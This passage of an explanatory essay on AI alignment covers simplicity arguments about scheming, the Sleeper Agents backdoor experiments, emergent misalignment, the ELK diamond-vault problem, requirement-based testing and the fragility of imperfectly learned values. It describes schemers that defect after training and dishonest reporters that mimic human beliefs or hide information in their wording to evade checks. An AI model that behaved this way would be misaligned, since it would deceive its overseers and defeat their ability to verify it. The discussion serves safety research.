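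With seven-bit inputs, a rule that cooperates on all 128 possible inputs is about 7 bits shorter than one that cooperates on all but one, because the second rule has to include the exception. A simplicity prior would therefore favour the uniform rule by about 128 to 1. If each input were 1,000 bits long, specifying a single exception could take 1,000 bits.

Carlsmith replies that a schemer need not have any exceptions. It seeks the same goal before and after it starts to defect, but acts differently because the circumstances have changed, just as an honest person's behaviour changes sharply when a traffic light turns red. The schemer also doesn't need a list of occasions on which to defect, since a model that can already predict the consequences of its actions can work them out.

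So the uniform rule is simpler as a description of behaviour, while the schemer's may be simpler as a description of what produces the behaviour. Carlsmith himself relies on the behavioural description when he responds to Belrose and Pope's parody of the simplicity argument. In the parody, a network fits its training data and then gives the same constant answer to everything else, since a constant is very simple. Carlsmith objects that following one function in training and switching to another afterwards does not seem simple. That is a good objection to the parody, but a schemer's behaviour also looks like a switch to anyone who does not know its goal. Which description matters depends on the kind of simplicity that training favours.

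The honest model can also have a single goal behind everything it does, and it does not need the schemer's additional reasoning. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* lists four properties that scheming depends on, including goal-directed behaviour and goals that extend beyond a single training episode. A capable assistant may need some goals to do its job, but it can follow instructions without wanting anything in the distant future. If long-term goals require additional machinery, the number of possible long-term goals matters less.

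### Evidence from trained models

In 2024, Hubinger and other researchers published Sleeper Agents, a set of experiments in which they trained language models to behave badly when a particular cue appeared, then gave them ordinary safety training. According to Hubinger, the safety training removed deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones, and he considers this strong evidence that training does not naturally eliminate it. A commenter under Belrose and Pope's post objected that the researchers had trained the deception in themselves. A model that came to deceive as a means to some other goal might respond differently to the same safety training. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether scheming would last once it existed, but little about whether simplicity would produce it.

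Research from 2025 and 2026 gives separate evidence on several of the premises. Mingard and colleagues measured a bias toward functions whose outputs compress well. By that measure, a schemer with rare lapses is slightly more complex than a model with none. The bias also varies with the activation function, so a conclusion about one network design may not hold for another.

Work on emergent misalignment supports Carlsmith's view that a network can easily turn a concept it already has into a guide for behaviour. If a little fine-tuning can produce a complicated character, whether malicious or helpful, the schemer gains little from having a simpler goal. A single direction controlled much of the effect, which is some evidence for a separable part like a goal slot. But the misaligned answers were too irregular, and depended too much on the format of the question, to fit the idea of a network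 with one fixed goal in a slot.

The values of Brown and Young's maze agents depended on which goals they were trained on and in what order. This counts against the prediction that training finds the simplest goal whatever the task. It fits accounts in which a schemer's goal develops from its training, and it makes arguments that ignore the path training takes less reliable. However, the agents were far too simple to scheme.

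In the closest parallel to a rule with exceptions, misalignment survived training on good answers but appeared only when a prompt resembled the earlier insecure code. Gradient descent can therefore leave a network that behaves well in most situations and badly in a few, even when a uniform rule would have fitted the later examples. However, this pattern results from the two sets of training data, and the experiment gives no sign that the models passed the standard tests to achieve a later goal.

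## Choosing a bias on purpose

Nobody chose the biases that may favour scheming, but designers could look for a bias that favours the values they want when other values fit the training data equally well. One of the most detailed attempts concerns honesty. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, described the problem of eliciting latent knowledge: how to train a model to report the information it has about things people can't see.

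### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. Its predictor takes the footage so far and a plan for operating the vault's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video people like best. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The video would look fine, but the predictor must represent the trick somewhere, or it could not have predicted the video.

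Engineers therefore add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two different reporters would get every training question right. The direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. The human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two reporters disagree only when a trick fools people, and in those cases people can't supply correct labels. If people mislabel even one training example, the human simulator gets the better score, because it reproduces the mistake.

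The human simulator is only one of many unwanted reporters. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out that any reporter that learns to reason for itself, instead of reading the predictor, could answer human-level questions well but fail on harder ones. A penalty that targets only the imitation of people would not rule out these other reporters.

Better data narrows the gap but doesn't close it. A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Those labels would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates a viewer who checks for every trick a human could invent. The second reporter would still miss an attack based on physics no human knows. AI assistants could teach people more physics, but a model may learn some things through gradient descent far more easily than anyone can explain them.

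Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy that gives feedback only on an agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is perfect. The proof does not rule out a good chance of success. It also does not rule out methods that look at how a network computes its answers, and Christiano and colleagues try several of these.

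### Penalties and their counterexamples

In Christiano and colleagues' method, one person proposes a way to train the reporter, and another looks for any plausible situation in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. They reject the proposal if they find even one such situation, however unlikely it is.

They first consider a penalty on complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person thinks, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The counterexample is a very large predictor. Suppose the model of a person takes 1 billion bits. If the dictionary has 10,000 entries of 20,000 bits each, it takes 200 million bits and the direct translator wins. But a predictor that represents the room as atoms or fields has nothing that corresponds directly to "a person is in the room", so each entry might take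 200,000 bits. The dictionary then takes 2 billion bits, and the penalty favours the human simulator. (The model of a person might grow too, if AI assistants have taught that person a great deal.)

A penalty on computation might work better. The human simulator has to reason about the whole video to answer even one question, while the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. But looking things up could be slow in a predictor with 10 trillion variables, while simulating a person would take a fixed amount of computation if the training questions required only fairly easy reasoning. With a large enough predictor, the human simulator would again have the lower penalty. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less damaging than the first, because a cleverly designed training set might contain problems hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting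 advantage.

The next idea uses the order in which the predictor computes events. Suppose it simulates them minute by minute. A thief takes the diamond in minute 10, and the fake picture tears in minute 50. The direct translator can answer once the predictor has reached minute 10, but the human simulator needs the results for minute 50 to determine whether the viewer will notice. One penalty discourages the reporter from depending on later variables by counting all the computation used to produce whatever it reads. A second penalty, on the reporter's own computation, stops it from reading only the starting conditions and redoing the predictor's work.

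In the counterexample, a careful thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the camera is compromised, it is already clear that people will think the diamond is safe, but the predictor has not yet computed whether it will be stolen. A reporter can therefore finish sooner if it answers "safe" whenever the diamond is safe or people will think it is. The penalty rewards this shortcut if it ever saves time in training.

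Engineers could also penalise a reporter for working with many different predictors. The direct translator is like a dictionary for one predictor, so changing how that predictor represents the diamond would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The human simulator would still work as long as it could find the video. But it could avoid the penalty by checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check is simple if the predictor has a short description, and even a huge predictor can have one. For example, a simulation of every atom in the room could follow a few simple laws.

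People could also compare answers across cases. If two situations are nearly identical and the reporter mentions tampering only in the one where a viewer would notice it, they have reason to suspect the reporter. A dishonest reporter would then have to keep its answers consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that this is always possible, because otherwise consistency alone would determine the truth. They expect that choosing between consistent sets of answers will still require an inductive bias, such as trust in simple models that have worked before.

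### What the prize entries added

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas and received 197 proposals. It gave 32 of them between $5,000 and $20,000 each for getting past all the counterexamples it had listed, then described new counterexamples to the main proposals. *ELK prize results* includes a proposal to penalise abrupt changes in a reporter's answers. If a thief puts up the fake picture faster in each of a series of thefts, it eventually goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator reports every theft, but the human simulator reports them only until the picture goes up too fast to see, then abruptly switches to reporting that all is well.

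This would be a good test if small changes in the world always made small changes inside the predictor. But a predictor might store its knowledge as something like sentences, where adding just the word "not" reverses the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then also change abruptly.

Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter if its answers were useful to a second AI, since true answers carry more information than a viewer's mistaken beliefs. A dishonest reporter could earn this reward by hiding information in its choice of words. If the designers prevented that, it could hide the information in its answers to questions that people can't check.

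These counterexamples show that no single penalty is safe in every conceivable case, but not that the penalties would usually fail. Different penalties also fail in different circumstances, so a combination might work in a real system. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50 per cent. The counterexamples do show that each penalty favours honesty only if the predictor is built in a certain way, so the designers would need to know whether theirs is.

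### Concepts that any good learner would find

The counterexample to the complexity penalty depends on a predictor that has no concept close to "diamond". John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect such predictors to be rare. Under his natural abstraction hypothesis, the structure of the world makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature, pressure and volume are enough to predict nearly everything it does to its surroundings. A learner with limited memory would benefit from keeping those three numbers and discarding the molecular details, whatever its internal design. If "diamond", "person" and "what the owner wants" are summaries of this kind, a capable network should learn them without special instruction, and a short pointer should be enough to pick them out.

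Wentworth believes that the structure of the world favours certain groupings of objects, and the way children learn words gives this some support. A few labelled examples leave almost every possible grouping open, yet children often learn the meaning of "dog" from a handful, and children who saw different dogs end up with much the same concept. They must share a strong preference for certain groupings, which could come from the structure of the world or from the similarity of human brains.

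Neural networks offer a better test because their designs differ more. Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported in 2024 that more capable vision and language models tend to agree more about which things are similar. Researchers studying emergent misalignment also found similar internal directions for malicious characters in several models. But most of these networks learned from text or pictures that people produced, so they may have picked up human concepts from that data. Christiano and colleagues say that language models may think mostly in human concepts, but that some of their thinking may be quite alien and have no short explanation.

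Even if the hypothesis is right, a model can have a concept without pursuing it. The reward models built on Llama and Gemma could presumably both represent love and freedom, but they ranked the two concepts differently. A schemer also understands what its trainers want but pursues something else. If the hypothesis is right, the unwanted option may even become easier to learn, because what people believe and what they approve of are useful summaries too. In the vault, "the diamond is in the room" and "the viewer thinks the diamond is in the room" could both be natural concepts with short pointers, and the training labels would fit both.

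The hypothesis would help most in ruling out rival concepts that are complicated or arbitrary. It gives a reason to expect that the intended concept is among the simple candidates, contrary to many earlier arguments about how long a description of human values must be. It would not be enough on its own to choose between a few natural candidates.

### Asking instead of guessing

A system that can identify those candidates could ask people which one they meant. Researchers call this inductive ambiguity identification. In the parable of the tank classifier, a person might notice that the photographs' labels fit both "contains a tank" and "taken on a dim day", and ask for a picture of a tank in sunshine. One answer would provide the data to choose between the two rules, so the choice would not depend on the bias.

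The system's queries have to test rival interpretations, though, and not just borderline cases. Suppose the classifier already used brightness to detect tanks. To find the exact boundary, it might generate meaningless grey images of medium brightness and have the user label whether each one shows a tank. The user would answer no every time. The classifier would then learn that only very dark images contain tanks, and its confidence in the wrong concept would increase.

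In a simple version of the right method, the system keeps a list of N rules, one of which is the intended rule. It acts on its own only when all the remaining rules agree, and otherwise asks. Each correct answer eliminates at least one rule but never the intended one, so the system asks at most N − 1 questions and never makes a mistake. With 1,000 rules, it would ask at most 999 questions, or at most 10 if it could choose questions that each split the list in half.

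The bias still matters because it determines which rules are on the list, and a short list might leave out the intended one. But designers need much less from this bias than from one that has to select the intended rule outright, since it only has to include that rule among the serious candidates. The household robot would do well if "what the owner wants" and "tidy to the camera" were both on its list, even if the second were much simpler for its network.

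The method fails when people can't answer. If the two reporters disagree about whether a thief has fooled the camera, asking the viewer reveals only what the viewer believes, which is the human simulator's answer. A schemer is another problem, because it already knows what people meant and has no reason to ask. Asking is therefore suited to cases where a model is honestly confused about something people can judge.

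### Learning from many requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua present their proposal to replace a single score with many requirements as a way to reduce alignment to generalisation, from the requirements used in training to new ones. Each requirement consists of a measure of error ℓ, a source of situations D, and the highest acceptable average error τ. They assume a population of such requirements, with a probability for each, that represents what people want. The aim is to find a model with a low value of

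P(average error on D > τ),

which is the chance that it violates a requirement drawn at random.

The firmest results concern checking a finished model. The tester draws new requirements from the population and tries the model on fresh situations for each one. Suppose a violation counts as serious if the average error exceeds its limit by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing 35 situations per requirement exposes a serious violation at least half the time. If more than 1 per cent of requirements have serious violations, each draw has at least a 0.5 per cent chance of exposing one, so the model's chance of passing 600 draws is below 0.995^600, or about 5 per cent. The whole test takes 21,000 situations, however large or complicated the model is.

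They also give a training method. After each round, it gives more weight to the requirements that the latest model violated, then trains another model with the new weights. The final system picks one of these models at random each time it acts. This will satisfy all the training requirements on average, provided that some single model could satisfy every requirement by a margin and that training comes close to the best model for whatever weights it receives. They acknowledge that the second assumption is demanding. The guarantee can also require training many models. For 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 32,000 rounds, although fewer might be enough in practice.

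Neither result explains why a model trained on some requirements would satisfy the rest, so inductive bias is still needed to explain it. A model could satisfy 1,000 training requirements by learning what they have in common or by learning 1,000 separate habits. People can use the test to find out which of these happened, at least for requirements like those in the population. Like the Occam bound, the test gives no guarantee about situations from outside the source.

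They also suggest that an AI could generate the population of requirements, but warn that it might have the same blind spots as the model under test. No requirement can cover a trick that nobody can detect, because someone has to be able to measure the error. The approach seems most useful in areas such as driving, where people can recognise a failure once they think to look for it.

### When the encoding is almost right

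A test like this can leave a small share of errors. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, ask how much harm an agent could do if training captured human values only partly. Let f(x) be the value people give to a state of the world x, and g(x) the value the agent gives it. Training guarantees that g is close to f in some stated sense. The agent then makes states with a high g more and more likely. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if, as the agent's power grows without limit, the expected value of f falls to its minimum whatever optimisation method the agent uses.

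In the simplest example, an agent controls two railway switches. Each can send a train straight on or make it turn, and the trains crash if both turn.

| State of the switches | Human value (f) | Agent's value (g) |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent agrees with people about three states out of four. Suppose it chooses each state with probability proportional to e^(kg), where k measures its power. The expected human value is 0.50 at k = 0, where the agent chooses at random, and falls to 0.26 at k = 10 and 0.006 at k = 50. An agent with these values therefore does little harm when it is weak but nearly always causes the crash when it is strong.

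The general theorem covers any finite world in which people consider no state perfect. In such a world, a catastrophic g can pass the training guarantee if the guarantee allows a wrong value for even one state. With 20 switches there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 states, so agreement on 99.9999 per cent of them may not be enough to rule out a catastrophic g. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic g must give wrong values to all of those and one more. In a continuous world, where values change smoothly from state to state, no guarantee of close agreement on most states is strict enough, because adding a thin spike to f at the worst state can always produce a catastrophic g that passes.

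Cross and colleagues also consider an agent that cares about everything people care about but weighs it differently. A restaurant agent might value both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and sacrifice all the satisfaction to serve more meals. How much people lose depends on which combinations are possible. Suppose people value 2a + b and the agent values a + 2b. If the possible combinations fill a quarter circle, a² + b² ≤ 1, the combination the agent prefers gives people 80 per cent of the maximum possible value. If the limit is a straight line, a + b ≤ 1, it gives them only half.

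These theorems prove that harmful values can pass the test, but they don't show that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spiked function unnatural. Estimating the likelihood requires a prior over the values that training could produce, and they suggest a simplicity prior as the obvious choice. They add that the resulting estimate could be almost anything, depending on which universal computer defines simplicity.

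In the example with the 20 switches, naming one state takes 20 bits, and saying that it counts as the best might take roughly another 10. If the prior halves the weight for every extra bit, human values with one given spike are about a billion times less probable than human values without it. But the spike could be at any of about a million states, so all the spiked versions together have about 1/1,024 of the weight of the version without a spike. If most settings of the switches cause a crash, most of the spiked versions' weight belongs to agents that want a crash. The preference for simplicity helps a great deal here, but only because the example assumes that human values are the simple option.

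Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard an agent optimises. One design, the quantiliser, picks at random from the options it ranks highest. If it chose from the top 1 per cent of the million states, it would pick a single spiked state about once in 10,500 choices. It would also often miss the best option, and it would give little protection if the agent were wrong about a large share of the top 1 per cent. But a small error in the agent's values would do much less harm, so choosing the right bias matters less.

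### Where the knowledge comes from

LeCun's team chose a good bias for reading digits because they knew how pen strokes behave. Designers who lack such knowledge can try to extract it from data, as Teney and colleagues did when they tuned activation functions on particular datasets. When they scrambled the order of the text before tuning, the functions worked very poorly, so the useful bias had come from the structure of the data. Functions tuned on one type of mathematics question mostly did not help with other types, so the tuning data have to resemble the task.

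Designers could try the same with the reporter. They could build small predictors whose every trick people can detect, test many penalties on them, and keep whichever one reliably produced the direct translator. They would then apply that penalty to a predictor that holds information they lack. The experiment is sensible, and success on many kinds of small predictor would be real evidence for the penalty. But a penalty that works on all the small predictors might still fail on the large one, as the complexity penalty does when the dictionary gets too long, so the designers would still be guessing about how the penalty generalises.

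Studying the large predictor directly would depend less on that second guess. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving the code of a simulation of our own universe. People might need only a few years to match parts of the code to everyday objects, even if writing it themselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. The right match might also be obvious once found. Christiano and colleagues are not satisfied with that hope, because nobody has yet described how people would recognise the right match in every case.

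The diamond's location is a question of fact, so better science could in principle supply everything the designers need. It is less clear that science would be enough for the household robot. Its designers could learn exactly how its network represents the owner's late-night crisp eating, her regret the next morning and her wish to eat fewer crisps, but they would still have to decide which of these should guide the robot. Their choice of bias would depend on a normative assumption as well as on facts about networks.
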